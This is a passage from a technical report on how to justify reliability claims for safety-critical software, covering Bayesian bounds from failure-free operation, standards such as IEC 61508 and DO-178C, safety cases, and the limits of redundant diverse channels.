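Assuming independence does little harm in the early rows of the table, but small doubts about it can matter a lot when the required confidence is high. In another of Salako and Zhao's examples, after 100,000 clean tests, the 99 percent bound is about one failure in 21,000 demands if the tests are independent. A prior doubt of 0.35 percent weakens the bound to one in ten, because that doubt alone keeps confidence in any stricter figure below 99 percent.

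### Logs that omit the type of failure

The monitor in the driverless car can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm, and many logs record only that it failed. Salako and Muhammad found that after one failure, leaving out the type can change the result by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct classifications. Restoring 95 percent confidence then takes roughly 10 billion further successes if the log omits the type of failure, and about 10 trillion if the log includes it.

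Both calculations return the lowest confidence that the evidence allows, yet the one with less evidence is more optimistic. This can happen when the failure was a missed danger. The assessor has stated a belief about the monitor's total failure rate but hardly any about how that rate divides between missed dangers and false alarms. The most pessimistic possibility is that a good monitor's rare failures are nearly all false alarms, which would make a missed danger strong evidence that this monitor is not a good one. An assessor who knows only that something went wrong can't draw that conclusion, since even a good monitor fails occasionally. If the log doesn't record the type of failure, it lacks this evidence against the system, and treating the remaining evidence cautiously doesn't make up for the omission.

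As a remedy, Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every possible combination of failure types and keeping the lowest result. For two failures, the combinations are two misses, two false alarms, or one of each. For any given prior, the confidence from an incomplete log is a weighted average of the confidences from the complete logs consistent with it, so it is never below the lowest of them. The size of the gap in their example depends on assuming that either type of failure could be as rare as one in a million billion. An assessor who could rule out such extreme values would find a smaller gap.

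### What the standards accept

Annex D of Part 7 is one of two places where IEC 61508 deals with operating history, and it contains the table of failure-free hours for each safety integrity level. The annex is advisory and reserves the technique for people competent in statistics. Ladkin and Littlewood object that it contains less than a basic statistics course and never sets out the work needed to justify using the table. It also calls the approach "particularly appropriate" for operating systems, where Ladkin considers it close to infeasible.

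A past record can also count under the rules for equipment that is "proven in use". A user with enough evidence from very similar applications can skip the standard's measures for avoiding systematic faults, according to *Prior use*, a definition from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users. The 61508 Association's *Technical Guide Proven in Use* (2023) calls the requirements very demanding. At a minimum, the user needs a formal system for collecting failure data and separating dangerous failures from safe ones, and a way to judge from the data what level of safety the equipment can support. The user must still do the calculation for random hardware failures and follow the rules on how the system must behave when it detects a fault, according to *Can an E/E/PE safety-related system contain hardware and/or software that was not*, a help page from the manufacturer Omron. If the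 earlier conditions of use differed in any way, the user also needs further analysis and tests.

IEC (2016), a separate specification for existing software, allows proven-in-use claims only for SIL 1 and SIL 2. Ladkin's client needed SIL 3, so it could not make such a claim however many hours the logs contained, even though the table in Annex D goes up to SIL 4.

The third edition of IEC 61508 will revise Annex D with new wording, explanations and examples, according to Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-7 ED3*. The catalogue entry *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, from Albania's standards body DPS, lists the new Part 3 as the successor to both the 2010 text and the 2016 specification. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development* page.

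Daniels and Tudor point out that DO-178C, the standard for airliner software, still gives no guidance on predicting software reliability, for much the same reason that its committees gave in 1992. It treats service history separately, as an alternative kind of evidence that a maker can submit to the certification authority. Industry wants more scope to use such evidence, and in 2021 a joint committee of the bodies behind the standard was working on guidance for service history and for commercial and open-source software.

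Daniels and Tudor reject most statistical claims based on operating hours, but they defend DO-178C partly by citing its service record. They report that in nearly thirty years, no airliner was lost in passenger service because software developed to the standard failed to implement its requirements correctly. This record covers many different programs, so it is evidence about a way of developing software, and the same conditions apply to it. It counts for a new program only if the developers work in much the same way on a similar kind of problem, and if investigators would have recognised a software failure when there was one.

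### Where a figure is still useful

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that refusing to estimate a failure rate for software has drawbacks too. Suppose a system fails if component C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. C has a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 and the backup 1 in 100. Some engineers enter an absurdly small rate for the program, which leads them to conclude that C is the main risk and spend their money on it. But if the evidence supports only 1 in 100 for the program, and the program and backup fail independently, both will fail together at a rate of 1 in 10,000. That is ten times the rate of C, so the money should go to the program and its backup first. An estimate that is right to within a factor of ten is enough for this decision.

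Some programs are also small enough to test on every possible input. Ashmore's team ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, including checking that each answer was right. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags has 2²⁷ possible inputs, about 134 million, which a 32-core machine could test at that rate in under four hours. After a complete test, the new use doesn't have to match the old profile, because every input it could produce has already been tested. When the full set is too large, testers may still be able to cover every input that should trigger a safety action. They would then have to address the risk of needless triggering separately.

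Ashmore's favourable cases are close to those that Ladkin and Littlewood accept. They are small programs whose response to each input does not depend on what came before. The results still depend on correct requirements, test hardware that behaves like the real hardware, and a reliable way of checking answers. Testers have to sample the inputs of larger programs, so the operational profile matters again. Ashmore suggests testing against several plausible profiles when the right one is uncertain. With independent demands, 4.61 million successful tests support a failure probability of one in a million with 99 percent confidence, and Ashmore's 32-core machine could run them in about eight minutes. For real-time software, the same claim takes 4.61 million hours of testing, which Ashmore says is "stretching the bounds of plausibility".

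## What can other evidence add to a failure-free record?

The rule of three uses only the failure-free record, but an assessor usually knows much more about a system than how long it has run. Engineers may have inspected every line of its code and proved mathematically that the code meets its specification. The maker may have followed a strict development standard. In a Bayesian analysis, this evidence goes into the prior. A favourable prior lets the same failure-free run support a stronger claim, but the strength of that claim then depends on how good the reasons for the prior are.

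### Why a full prior is hard to defend

A full prior gives a probability for every possible failure rate. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues say that experts find it hard to supply even one or two of these probabilities. Their example is the licensing of Sizewell B in the early 1990s. The software in its main protection system was originally required to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence for this figure was strong enough. The regulators accepted one in 1,000 after a review of the whole plant showed that this was sufficient, partly because a stronger reliability claim could be made for a simpler hardware backup. It was never clear how confident anyone was in either figure.

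People judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that experts in critical software rarely get this feedback, because they work on comparatively few products and seldom learn the true failure probability of a good one.

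Assessors often fill the gap with a mathematically convenient curve, which adds beliefs that nobody has justified. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that when a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion can depend heavily on these added beliefs.

Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that a system has no faults, and spreads the other 10 percent evenly over all failure probabilities from zero to one. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the calculated chance of any failure in the next 1,000 is only about 1 in 18,000. The chance is this low because nearly all the faulty systems in this prior fail so often that a short test rules them out. The prior is therefore less cautious than it looks, even though it assumes that a faulty system would fail on half of all demands on average. If the assessor does not assume anything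 about how often a faulty system would fail, the same 90 percent belief and the same test show only that the chance is at most about 1 in 38.

### The least favourable prior

That second figure comes from conservative Bayesian inference. In Strigini and Povyakalo's version, the assessor states only *c*, the probability that the system has no design fault that could cause the failure in question. If the system has such a fault, it fails on each demand with some unknown probability *q*, and its chance of surviving *n* demands is *x* = (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

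A faultless system survives any number of demands. So the chance of surviving the first *n* is *c* + (1 − *c*)*x*, and the chance of surviving those and another *n* is *c* + (1 − *c*)*x*². Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that a system with a clean record over *n* demands will survive *n* more. For *c* = 0.9, this is

(0.9 + 0.1*x*²) / (0.9 + 0.1*x*)

The assessor does not know *x*, so the method uses whichever value gives the lowest answer. The table shows the results for different values of *x* after 1,000 failure-free demands.

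| If faulty, fails about once in | Chance that a faulty system survived the test (*x*) | Chance of 1,000 more clean demands, *c* = 0.9 | Same, *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 demands | 1% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| 620 demands | 20% | 98.3% | 86.7% |
| 1,100 demands | 41% | 97.4% | 82.8% |
| 1,400 demands | 49% | 97.4% | 83.2% |
| 4,500 demands | 80% | 98.4% | 91.1% |
| 99,500 demands | 99% | 99.9% | 99.5% |

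The worst case is a faulty system with roughly even odds of passing the test. A system that failed often would probably have failed during the test, so the clean run makes that case unlikely, and one that fails very rarely would probably get through the next 1,000 demands too. The minimum chance of getting through those demands is 2√*c* / (1 + √*c*), which is about 97.4 percent for *c* = 0.9 (at *x* near 0.49) and about 82.8 percent for *c* = 0.5 (at *x* near 0.41).

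The assessor who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely could give only even odds. An assessor using the conservative method reaches even odds when *c* is only 11 percent. When *c* is zero, the method guarantees nothing, because treating every failure rate as equally likely is also a prior, and the conservative assessor has not adopted it.

The advantage is greatest over long periods. With *c* = 0.9, a system that has survived *n* demands has at least a 94 percent chance of surviving another 5*n*, and the figure never drops below 90 percent, however many more demands the system faces. The even-odds assessor gives 17 percent for 5*n* and close to zero for much longer periods. For a protection system that is expected to face 100 demands in its lifetime and has passed 1,000 realistic tests, the conservative figure is 99.6 percent, against 91 percent for the even-odds assessor.

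A belief that a program has no faults also avoids some of the problems with operational profiles, because a fault-free program works correctly however often each kind of demand arises. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore argue that the claim can still hold when the product is put to a new use, provided that the range of demands and the required responses stay the same.

The result is conservative only for the question it was derived to answer. After the test, the probability that the system is faultless has a different worst case, in which any fault causes failures so rarely that the test had no real chance of revealing it. In that case, the guaranteed probability is still 90 percent.

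### When the belief is wrong

If a system has a 90 percent chance of being faultless, people exposed to it will want to know how bad the other 10 percent could be. Some of the reasoning at Sizewell B seemed to be that experts who were fairly confident of one failure in 10,000 demands could safely treat one in 1,000 as certain. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues tested this kind of argument. If an expert believes with probability 1 − *d* that the failure probability is below *y*, the worst prior consistent with that belief puts the chance of failure on the next demand at *d* + *y* − *dy*. For someone who is 99 percent sure that the failure probability is below one in 100,000, that chance is about one in 100. An expert would have to be about 99.9 percent sure to justify one in 1,000 from belief alone.

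The assessor may also be able to limit how bad the system could be if the main claim is false. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider a system that its assessors are 99 percent sure fails no more than once in a billion demands. If they are wrong, it fails at most once in 1,000. The upper bound on the risk at the next demand is then

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

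Almost all of this comes from the second term, so replacing one in a billion with one in a trillion would make practically no difference to the risk in early use. Reducing the 1 percent doubt, or showing that a mistaken claim could not be very wrong, would help more. In an example from Strigini (2025), 90 percent of newly certified airliner models have an accident at most once in 10 million flights, but the other 10 percent have one in every 100 flights. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of up to about one in 1,000.

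Failure-free operation gradually lowers the upper bound on risk. If assessors begin 80 percent sure that the risk of failure is no higher than one in 100,000 per mission, about 1,000 failure-free missions lower the bound for the next mission to one in 10,000. The bound approaches one in 100,000 only as the number of failure-free missions grows without limit.

### Where *c* comes from

Standards for critical software mainly require evidence that the software has no faults. DO-178C, the airliner standard, has 71 objectives for the most critical software and 69, 62 and 26 for the next three levels (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014, *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*). Much of the work consists of examining requirements, specifications and code, which does not produce a failure rate. Rushby and his co-authors propose that more assurance work gives certifiers more confidence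 that the software has no serious faults, and that this confidence makes a low probability of failure believable.

Strigini and Povyakalo describe two ways to put a number on that confidence. A maker could count how many similar products, built the same way, turned out to be fault-free. By the rule of three, 30 such products without a single faulty one would support, with 95 percent confidence, the claim that at least 90 percent of products from that process are fault-free. Raising the claim to 99 percent would require 300. Alternatively, the maker could estimate how many faults the program had before verification and what share of them the verification usually catches.

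The weakness of both approaches is that nobody can be certain an old product was faultless. Years of trouble-free use show only that its failure probability was zero or very small. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest replacing zero with a very small failure probability. The conservative calculation still works for periods short enough that a failure at that rate would be unlikely.

Formal proof is the strongest kind of analysis, but it establishes only that a program matches a formal specification. The specification may be wrong, and so may the software that checks the proof. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, 2016) accounts for both possibilities when deriving a probability of perfection from proof. It also derives this probability from test results and from development practice. Some of the resulting figures are very conservative.

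There is little evidence on how well any of these practices work. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complain that nobody collects figures on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false. They also found that users of IEC 61508 do not agree on what reliability a maker can claim for following the practices for a given safety integrity level. Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that had met a given group of objectives would ever fail because of a flaw those objectives should have caught. They also proposed counting how many such systems had operated without revealing such a flaw.

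The service record that Daniels and Tudor cite for DO-178C is probably the best evidence of this kind. It is encouraging, but it counts only lost airliners and excludes software that correctly carried out a wrong requirement. It therefore supports the claim that catastrophic coding faults are rare, which is a narrower claim than that the software has no dangerous faults. Careful development also produced the early Space Shuttle software, which had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight.

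### The verdict after twenty years

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* concluded in 1993 that combining test results with other evidence lets assessors justify a higher level of reliability, but not one high enough for the most demanding systems. It found no way to validate the reliability requirements of those systems when they rely on complex software.

Littlewood and Strigini still held this view in 2011. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but the doubt was now mostly about whether the test equipment simulated real conditions accurately and whether the program that judged the answers was correct. Meanwhile, the protection system of a proposed British reactor, the UK EPR, was allowed to fail on no more than one demand in a billion, a limit a hundred times stricter than the one for Sizewell B twenty years earlier.

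Littlewood and Strigini rejected two common readings of their work. Some people cited it for a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, but the two had meant that the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. Others used it to defend certifying airliner software without any figure, on the grounds that nobody could demonstrate one. Littlewood and Strigini thought an honest calculation might show little reason for confidence before a system entered service, and they thought decision makers should know this. They said that if they rewrote the 1993 paper, they would mainly put more emphasis on confidence.

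### Starting small

A new airliner may make only about 1,000 test flights before certification, while all the aircraft of a successful type may make 100 million to a billion over their lifetime. Rushby and colleagues suggest that certifiers initially need only enough confidence for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without trouble, they provide evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet.

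Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, turned this practice into a calculation. The decision maker chooses an acceptable chance of a mishap, and the conservative method gives the confidence horizon, the amount of future operation that stays within that chance. The horizon is a fixed multiple of past operation, and the multiple depends on *c*. The table gives some of their figures for how strong the belief in freedom from faults must be for each multiple.

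| Future operation as a multiple of past operation | Same horizon in calendar time, with steady production | *c* needed for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 1.45 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 9 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

In the last row, *c* has to be almost as high as the confidence required, so the record contributes little to a distant prediction. In the first row, past operation contributes much more.

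The second column is for a factory that adds vehicles at a constant rate, so total operation grows with the square of time. The total reaches six times its current value when the elapsed time is √6, or about 2.45, times what it is now. The fleet therefore completes another five times its past operation in only about 1.45 times the period that has already passed.

In one example, five driverless vehicles work for two years in a restricted setting, such as a mine, without a mishap. With *c* at 92 percent, those 120 vehicle-months support 95 percent confidence in another 600 without a mishap. The same five vehicles would take ten years to accumulate 600 vehicle-months, but a fleet growing by ten vehicles a month would take only about ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year would extend that to more than 15 months.

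Expanding a fleet slowly does not make a faulty design safer. If *c* is 92 percent, the chance that the fleet will eventually have a mishap may be as high as 8 percent, however cautiously it expands. But if a fault causes frequent failures, the maker will probably discover it while few vehicles have it and can stop expanding the fleet.

The method suits simple systems that stay the same. Bishop and colleagues do not expect anyone to believe strongly that a car in ordinary traffic is completely free of faults. They suggest starting from a belief that the probability of a mishap is below some low limit, which works for a short trial. One test car might run for a month, followed by three for the next month and nine for the month after. If the initial belief is 80 percent and the required confidence is 90 percent, those 13 vehicle-months support 39 more, enough for the nine cars to run for another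 4.3 months. Over longer periods, the limit becomes a problem. If it is one in 1,000, the predicted reliability never gets better than that, even after a billion demands without a failure.

### After a failure or a change

A single failure ends the process because it proves that the system is not faultless. An assessor who has stated no other belief must then allow for a system that fails almost every time, and no number of later successes can restore any confidence. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this realistic, because operators normally withdraw a supposedly faultless product after a failure, then either repair and reassess it or show that the failure had another cause.

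In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) extended the inference method behind the fleet calculation to assessors who state several beliefs and to systems that have failed. Confidence can recover after a failure if the assessor also gave some probability to a range of low but non-zero failure rates. If that range runs from one in a million to one in 100,000, enough further successes can raise the guaranteed chance of surviving 10,000 demands to about 90 percent. If the range extends up to one in 1,000, this guaranteed chance cannot exceed 0.005 percent.

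Salako and Muhammad also measured how much a standard result depends on the detailed shape of the prior. If the prior treats all failure probabilities as equally likely, 4,602 demands without a failure give a 99 percent chance that the next 46 will also be failure-free. They kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three broad ranges, then looked for the least favourable prior that agreed with them. Reaching the same 99 percent then took 46,861 failure-free demands, about ten times as many.

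When there is little data on an updated driverless car, its earlier driving can strengthen the case that it is safe, according to work summarised in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) deals with a car that moves to a new area with fewer difficult situations. The assessor begins with 80 percent confidence in its safety, and 200 clean scenarios in the new area raise this to 84.4 percent. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old area raises it to 89.9 percent, where it levels off. This limit depends on the assessor's initial beliefs, including how sure the assessor was that the new area is no more dangerous than the old one.

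### Arguing the case

A safety case has to combine all this evidence into one argument. For the reactor's shutdown computer, the main claim might be that it fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. That could rest on four smaller claims: the specification covers every condition that requires a shutdown, the code meets the specification, the test demands resemble real ones, and the plant installed the version the engineers tested. If the doubt about each is at most 1 percent, the chance that at least one is false is at most 4 percent, whether or not the doubts are related. If nobody can say how badly the computer would perform when one of the claims is false, the safety case has to allow for it failing on every demand, so the 4 percent doubt alone could mean a 1 in 25 chance of failure on any given demand.

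*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a method devised by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, treats a safety case as an approximation to a logical proof, in which the claim should follow from the reasons given without gaps. Users must also look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. They record each defeater in the case and how they dealt with it, so that later reviewers can check their answer. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call their goal "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision.

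*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) gives the example of an argument that a small drone is safe because it has completed 100 flights without any issues. Like the surgeon's 100 operations without a death, that record is consistent with a 3 percent failure rate. Another example is an argument that a four-rotor drone will complete a mission because a fixed-wing one did, without showing that the differences between them are irrelevant.

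It is hard to turn the list of answered doubts into a number. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes one proposal, which is to count how many of the identified defeaters the team has resolved. Resolving eight out of ten is better than resolving six, but the count doesn't show how much better, and a team that searches less thoroughly will find fewer defeaters to resolve. Assurance 2.0 adds subjective probabilities once the logic is sound, and *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) presents a new way to calculate them.

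Many practitioners doubt that such figures are reliable in absolute terms. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) acknowledges this but still applies Assurance 2.0 to a safety case about the misuse of an AI model for cyberattacks, because comparing the figures can help, for example, in deciding which defeater to tackle first.

Reviewers can also ask for separate lines of evidence. Bishop and colleagues (2022) explain that Britain's nuclear regulator wants a safety case to have two "legs". One shows that the maker developed the system well, and the other consists of independent checks, including statistical tests. The second leg is most useful when it could reveal an error in the first. If the specification contains the wrong temperature limit, and the testers use the same specification to decide which answers are correct, the program can be proved to meet the specification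 and pass every test while still using the wrong limit.

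## Does a second channel multiply safety?

When the evidence for a single channel cannot show that it meets a safety target, makers often add a second channel and multiply the two failure probabilities. For the reactor's shutdown system, multiplying two probabilities of one in 1,000 gave one in a million, which is valid only if the channels fail independently.

Multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities reduces the testing needed. By the rule of three, each channel needs about 3,000 demands without a failure to support a figure of one in a thousand with 95 percent confidence, while the complete system would need about 3 million to support one in a million directly. This thousandfold reduction depends entirely on the assumption that the channels fail independently.

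### Parts that wear out

The assumption that channels fail independently is most reasonable for random hardware failures. A burnt relay contact in one cabinet does not affect the relays in another. Butler and Finelli, who reject multiplying the channels' failure probabilities for software, find the assumption "not unreasonable" for physical faults if the channels have separate enclosures and power supplies, are electrically isolated and are well shielded from their surroundings. They add that nobody can prove or test the assumption even for physical faults.

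Some causes still reach both channels, such as a technician who makes the same mistake in both cabinets. Engineers usually allow for this with the beta factor, the share of a channel's failures that come from a cause that disables the other channels too. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology* describes it as the best-known and most widely used model of common-cause failure. If each channel fails with probability *p* and the beta factor is *β*, two channels fail together with a probability of about

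*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers two separate failures that happen to coincide. The table shows the result when each channel fails once in 1,000 demands and any one working channel is enough.

| Identical channels | All fail together, if independent | With *β* = 5% | With *β* = 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 19,600 | 1 in 8,280 |
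| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 8,330 |
| 4 | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 8,330 |

If 5 percent of a channel's failures have a shared cause, the second channel makes the system about 20 times as reliable instead of 1,000 times. Further channels add almost nothing, partly because the model assumes that a shared cause always disables every channel. The alpha-factor model instead uses separate fractions for causes that disable two channels, three channels and so on, so extra channels can still help.

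Beta is hard to estimate because common-cause failures are rare and few companies record them as such. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggest beta factors of 11 to 20 percent for the main types of equipment, where a standard industry handbook had 5 to 7 percent. For shutdown valves the figure rises from 5 percent to 12 percent, which would move a pair from the third column of the table to the fourth. Some installations had no common-cause failures in certain types of equipment, while in others the share was far above normal, so an average may be badly wrong for a particular plant.

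Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, questions whether beta stays the same when engineers improve the channels. Suppose they make each channel ten times more reliable, from one failure in 1,000 demands to one in 10,000. If beta stays at 5 percent, the pair also becomes about ten times more reliable. But if they removed only failures that affect one channel at a time, shared causes are as frequent as before. Beta then rises from 5 to 50 percent, and the pair still fails about once in 20,000 demands. Littlewood found little hard evidence on which case is closer to the truth.

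### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Channels can fail together even when no single event damages both. Littlewood describes a model published by R. P. Hughes in 1987, in which the same type of component is more likely to fail in some operating environments than in others. Suppose two emergency cooling pumps have the same design, and every pump of that design fails to start in one environment out of ten and starts in the other nine. One pump fails a tenth of the time, and so does the pair. If each pump instead had a one-in-ten chance of failing in every environment, the pair would fail only one time in 100.

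Design faults produce the same effect. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, start from all the programmers who might have written a given program. For each input *x*, they define *θ*(*x*) as the proportion whose program would fail on it. Later writers call this the difficulty of the input. Choosing two programmers at random, with no contact between them, makes their programs independent for any given input, so the chance that both fail on *x* is *θ*(*x*)². Averaging over the inputs that arise in use gives

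average of *θ*² = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

Multiplying the two versions' average failure probabilities gives the squared average. Variance is never negative, so on average two versions fail together at least as often as this multiplication predicts. The predicted and actual rates are equal only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are hard, and that each version fails on a hard input with probability 0.1 and never fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 0.01 × 0.1, or one input in 1,000. Both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the one in 1,000,000 expected if their failures were independent. If one version has just failed, the input must be hard, so the other version's chance of failing on it is 10 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

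The result depends on how concentrated the difficulty is. In every row of the next table, a single version fails once in 1,000 inputs.

| Share of inputs that are hard | Chance that a version fails on a hard input | Both versions fail |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 1 in 1 million |
| 10% | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

A low failure rate does not show that versions fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with an invented population of programmers whose versions all handle the same 99 percent or so of inputs correctly. Even the hardest inputs cause failures in only one version in ten, and the average version fails once in 5,000 inputs. If the versions failed independently, a majority vote among five would be wrong less than once in a billion inputs. Because the example assumes that some inputs are harder than others, reaching that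 level takes 17 versions.

Voting can also increase errors. When more than half of all programmers would get an input wrong, a majority vote will probably be wrong too, and adding versions makes this more likely. The shutdown system avoids that problem because either channel can act alone. Adding a third version to it cannot raise the probability that all versions fail together, but may not lower it much. In the example where 1 percent of inputs are hard, the third version lowers that probability by a factor of ten rather than a thousand. If every version always fails on the hard inputs, the third makes no difference.

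Programs can fail together even when their programmers make different mistakes. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, explains how the structure of the task can cause this. Suppose a reactor shutdown program has to act if any one of several conditions is true, and each of two versions miscalculates a different condition. On most demands another condition is also true, so both versions shut the reactor down despite their errors. If no other condition is true on one demand in 100, the errors can cause failures only on those demands. Even if the errors are independent, the versions then fail together about 100 times as often as multiplying their failure rates would predict.

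The Eckhardt–Lee result is an average over the pairs that programmers might have written, and a particular pair may be much better or worse. Two programs that each fail once in 1,000 inputs may have different faults and never fail together, or may share one fault and always fail together. An assessor has to judge the pair installed in the plant, and the average alone can't show how often its two programs fail together.

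### Making the difficulties differ

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately work in different ways, for instance with different programming languages or test methods. Each method, A and B, now has its own difficulty function, and the chance that both versions fail is

(average of *θ*_A) × (average of *θ*_B) + covariance of *θ*_A and *θ*_B

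The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard under one method tend to be hard under the other. If they tend to be easy under the other, the covariance is negative, and both channels fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose each method in the earlier example has its own 1 percent of hard inputs. If the two sets are the same, the versions fail together once in 10,000 inputs, as before. If the methods share a tenth of their hard inputs, the versions fail together once in 100,000. The rate falls to one in a million only if the overlap is no larger than expected by chance, or one hard input in a hundred. With no overlap, the versions never fail together.

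Bishop describes two reactor protection programs, each with a fault. One fault could only turn an output into a 1 and the other could only turn it into a 0, so at least one of the programs was always right.

Multiplying the failure rates can still underestimate the rate at which both versions fail by much more than it can overestimate it. If each version fails on one in 1,000 inputs, multiplying gives a joint failure rate of one in a million. Negative covariance can lower that rate to zero at most, while positive covariance can raise it as high as one in 1,000.

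Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that if the individual versions are equally reliable, two different methods still give a lower chance of joint failure on average than one method used twice, even when the covariance is positive. But a second method can be so much less reliable that using it makes joint failure more likely. For example, if programs written with method B fail on a fifth of the inputs that are hard under method A, an A–B pair fails on those inputs twice as often as two A programs would.

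Debugging makes each version more reliable, but it may also make the versions more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* models this trade-off. If both teams use the same test cases, for example, they tend to remove the faults those cases reveal and leave faults in the same untested places.

### Why tests cannot settle it

Butler and Finelli considered three programs that vote on every output. If each is wrong once in a million executions and they fail independently, at least two are wrong together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution per second, the system fails about once in 93 million hours. Without independence, Butler and Finelli could say only that the chance of failure in an hour is between zero and about 1 percent.

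Running the programs together to look for coincident failures can wrongly suggest that they are independent. In another of their examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, so independence would imply one system failure in about 3 billion hours. Suppose the programs fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would have about a 92 percent chance of seeing no coincident failure, and the testers might conclude that the programs were independent. They would then overstate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300. By the rule of three, 100 years without a coincident failure support only a claim of at most one failure in about 290,000 hours.

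For less reliable programs, it is feasible to test whether two versions fail independently. If each version fails on one in 100 inputs and the failures are independent, both should fail together on about one in 10,000, which a few hundred thousand inputs are enough to check. Experiments of this kind have mostly found evidence against independence. Even if they had supported it, applying the result to far more reliable programs would have required extrapolation. On this point, Butler and Finelli write that "negative results are possible, but never positive results".

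A test long enough to confirm that two particular channels fail independently would also measure how often they fail together. The assessor could then use that measurement instead of multiplying the channels' separate failure probabilities.

Butler and Finelli also considered replacing the assumption of independence with a formula that predicts joint failures from things testers can measure in a reasonable time. Showing that the formula holds for extremely reliable software would mean trying it on many such systems and testing each for more than 100,000 years. They left open the possibility of a mathematical reformulation that avoids the problem, but did not expect experiments to provide one.

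### Arguments that do not rely on tests

For physical failures, engineers can trace and block the routes by which a failure might spread from one channel to the other or a single cause might reach both. This is the strongest argument for independence that doesn't rely on testing, because electrical isolation and distance have known effects. But it covers only the routes that someone thought of, which is one reason to keep a beta factor in the calculation.

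Keeping programmers apart is a much weaker reason to multiply the channels' failure probabilities. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the teams have no influence on each other, yet the probability of joint failure still exceeds the product whenever some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others.

Using different methods could in principle be enough, but an assessor would have to know which inputs are hard under each method. Measuring that directly would take many separately written versions of the same program, and a real project pays for only two or three. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application. They extended this doubt to channels that use different sensors or physical principles, like the shutdown system's computer and relays. Such differences protect well against sensor failures, but the designers of both channels may still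 misjudge the same unusual situation.

Bishop considers an argument based on whether programs contain faults instead of how often they fail. If each of two programs has a 90 percent chance of being free of faults, the argument puts the chance that both are faulty at 1 percent. When either program can force a safe shutdown, the pair is dangerous only if both are faulty. Bishop calls this "essentially a gambling argument". It also multiplies two probabilities as if they were independent, so it fails in the same way if both teams work from a specification with the wrong temperature limit.

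Evidence about different classes of demand can at least rule out some excessive claims. Suppose 1 percent of demands on the shutdown system come during start-up, when each channel fails one time in 20, and on all other demands each fails one time in 2,000. Overall, each channel still fails about once in 1,000 demands. Multiplying these overall rates would give a joint failure once in a million demands. Multiplying the rates within each class, then adding the results weighted by each class's share of demands, gives about once in 40,000. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that a regulator could use this kind of calculation to limit the reliability claimed for the system. The true failure rate is probably higher, because some start-up demands will be harder than others.

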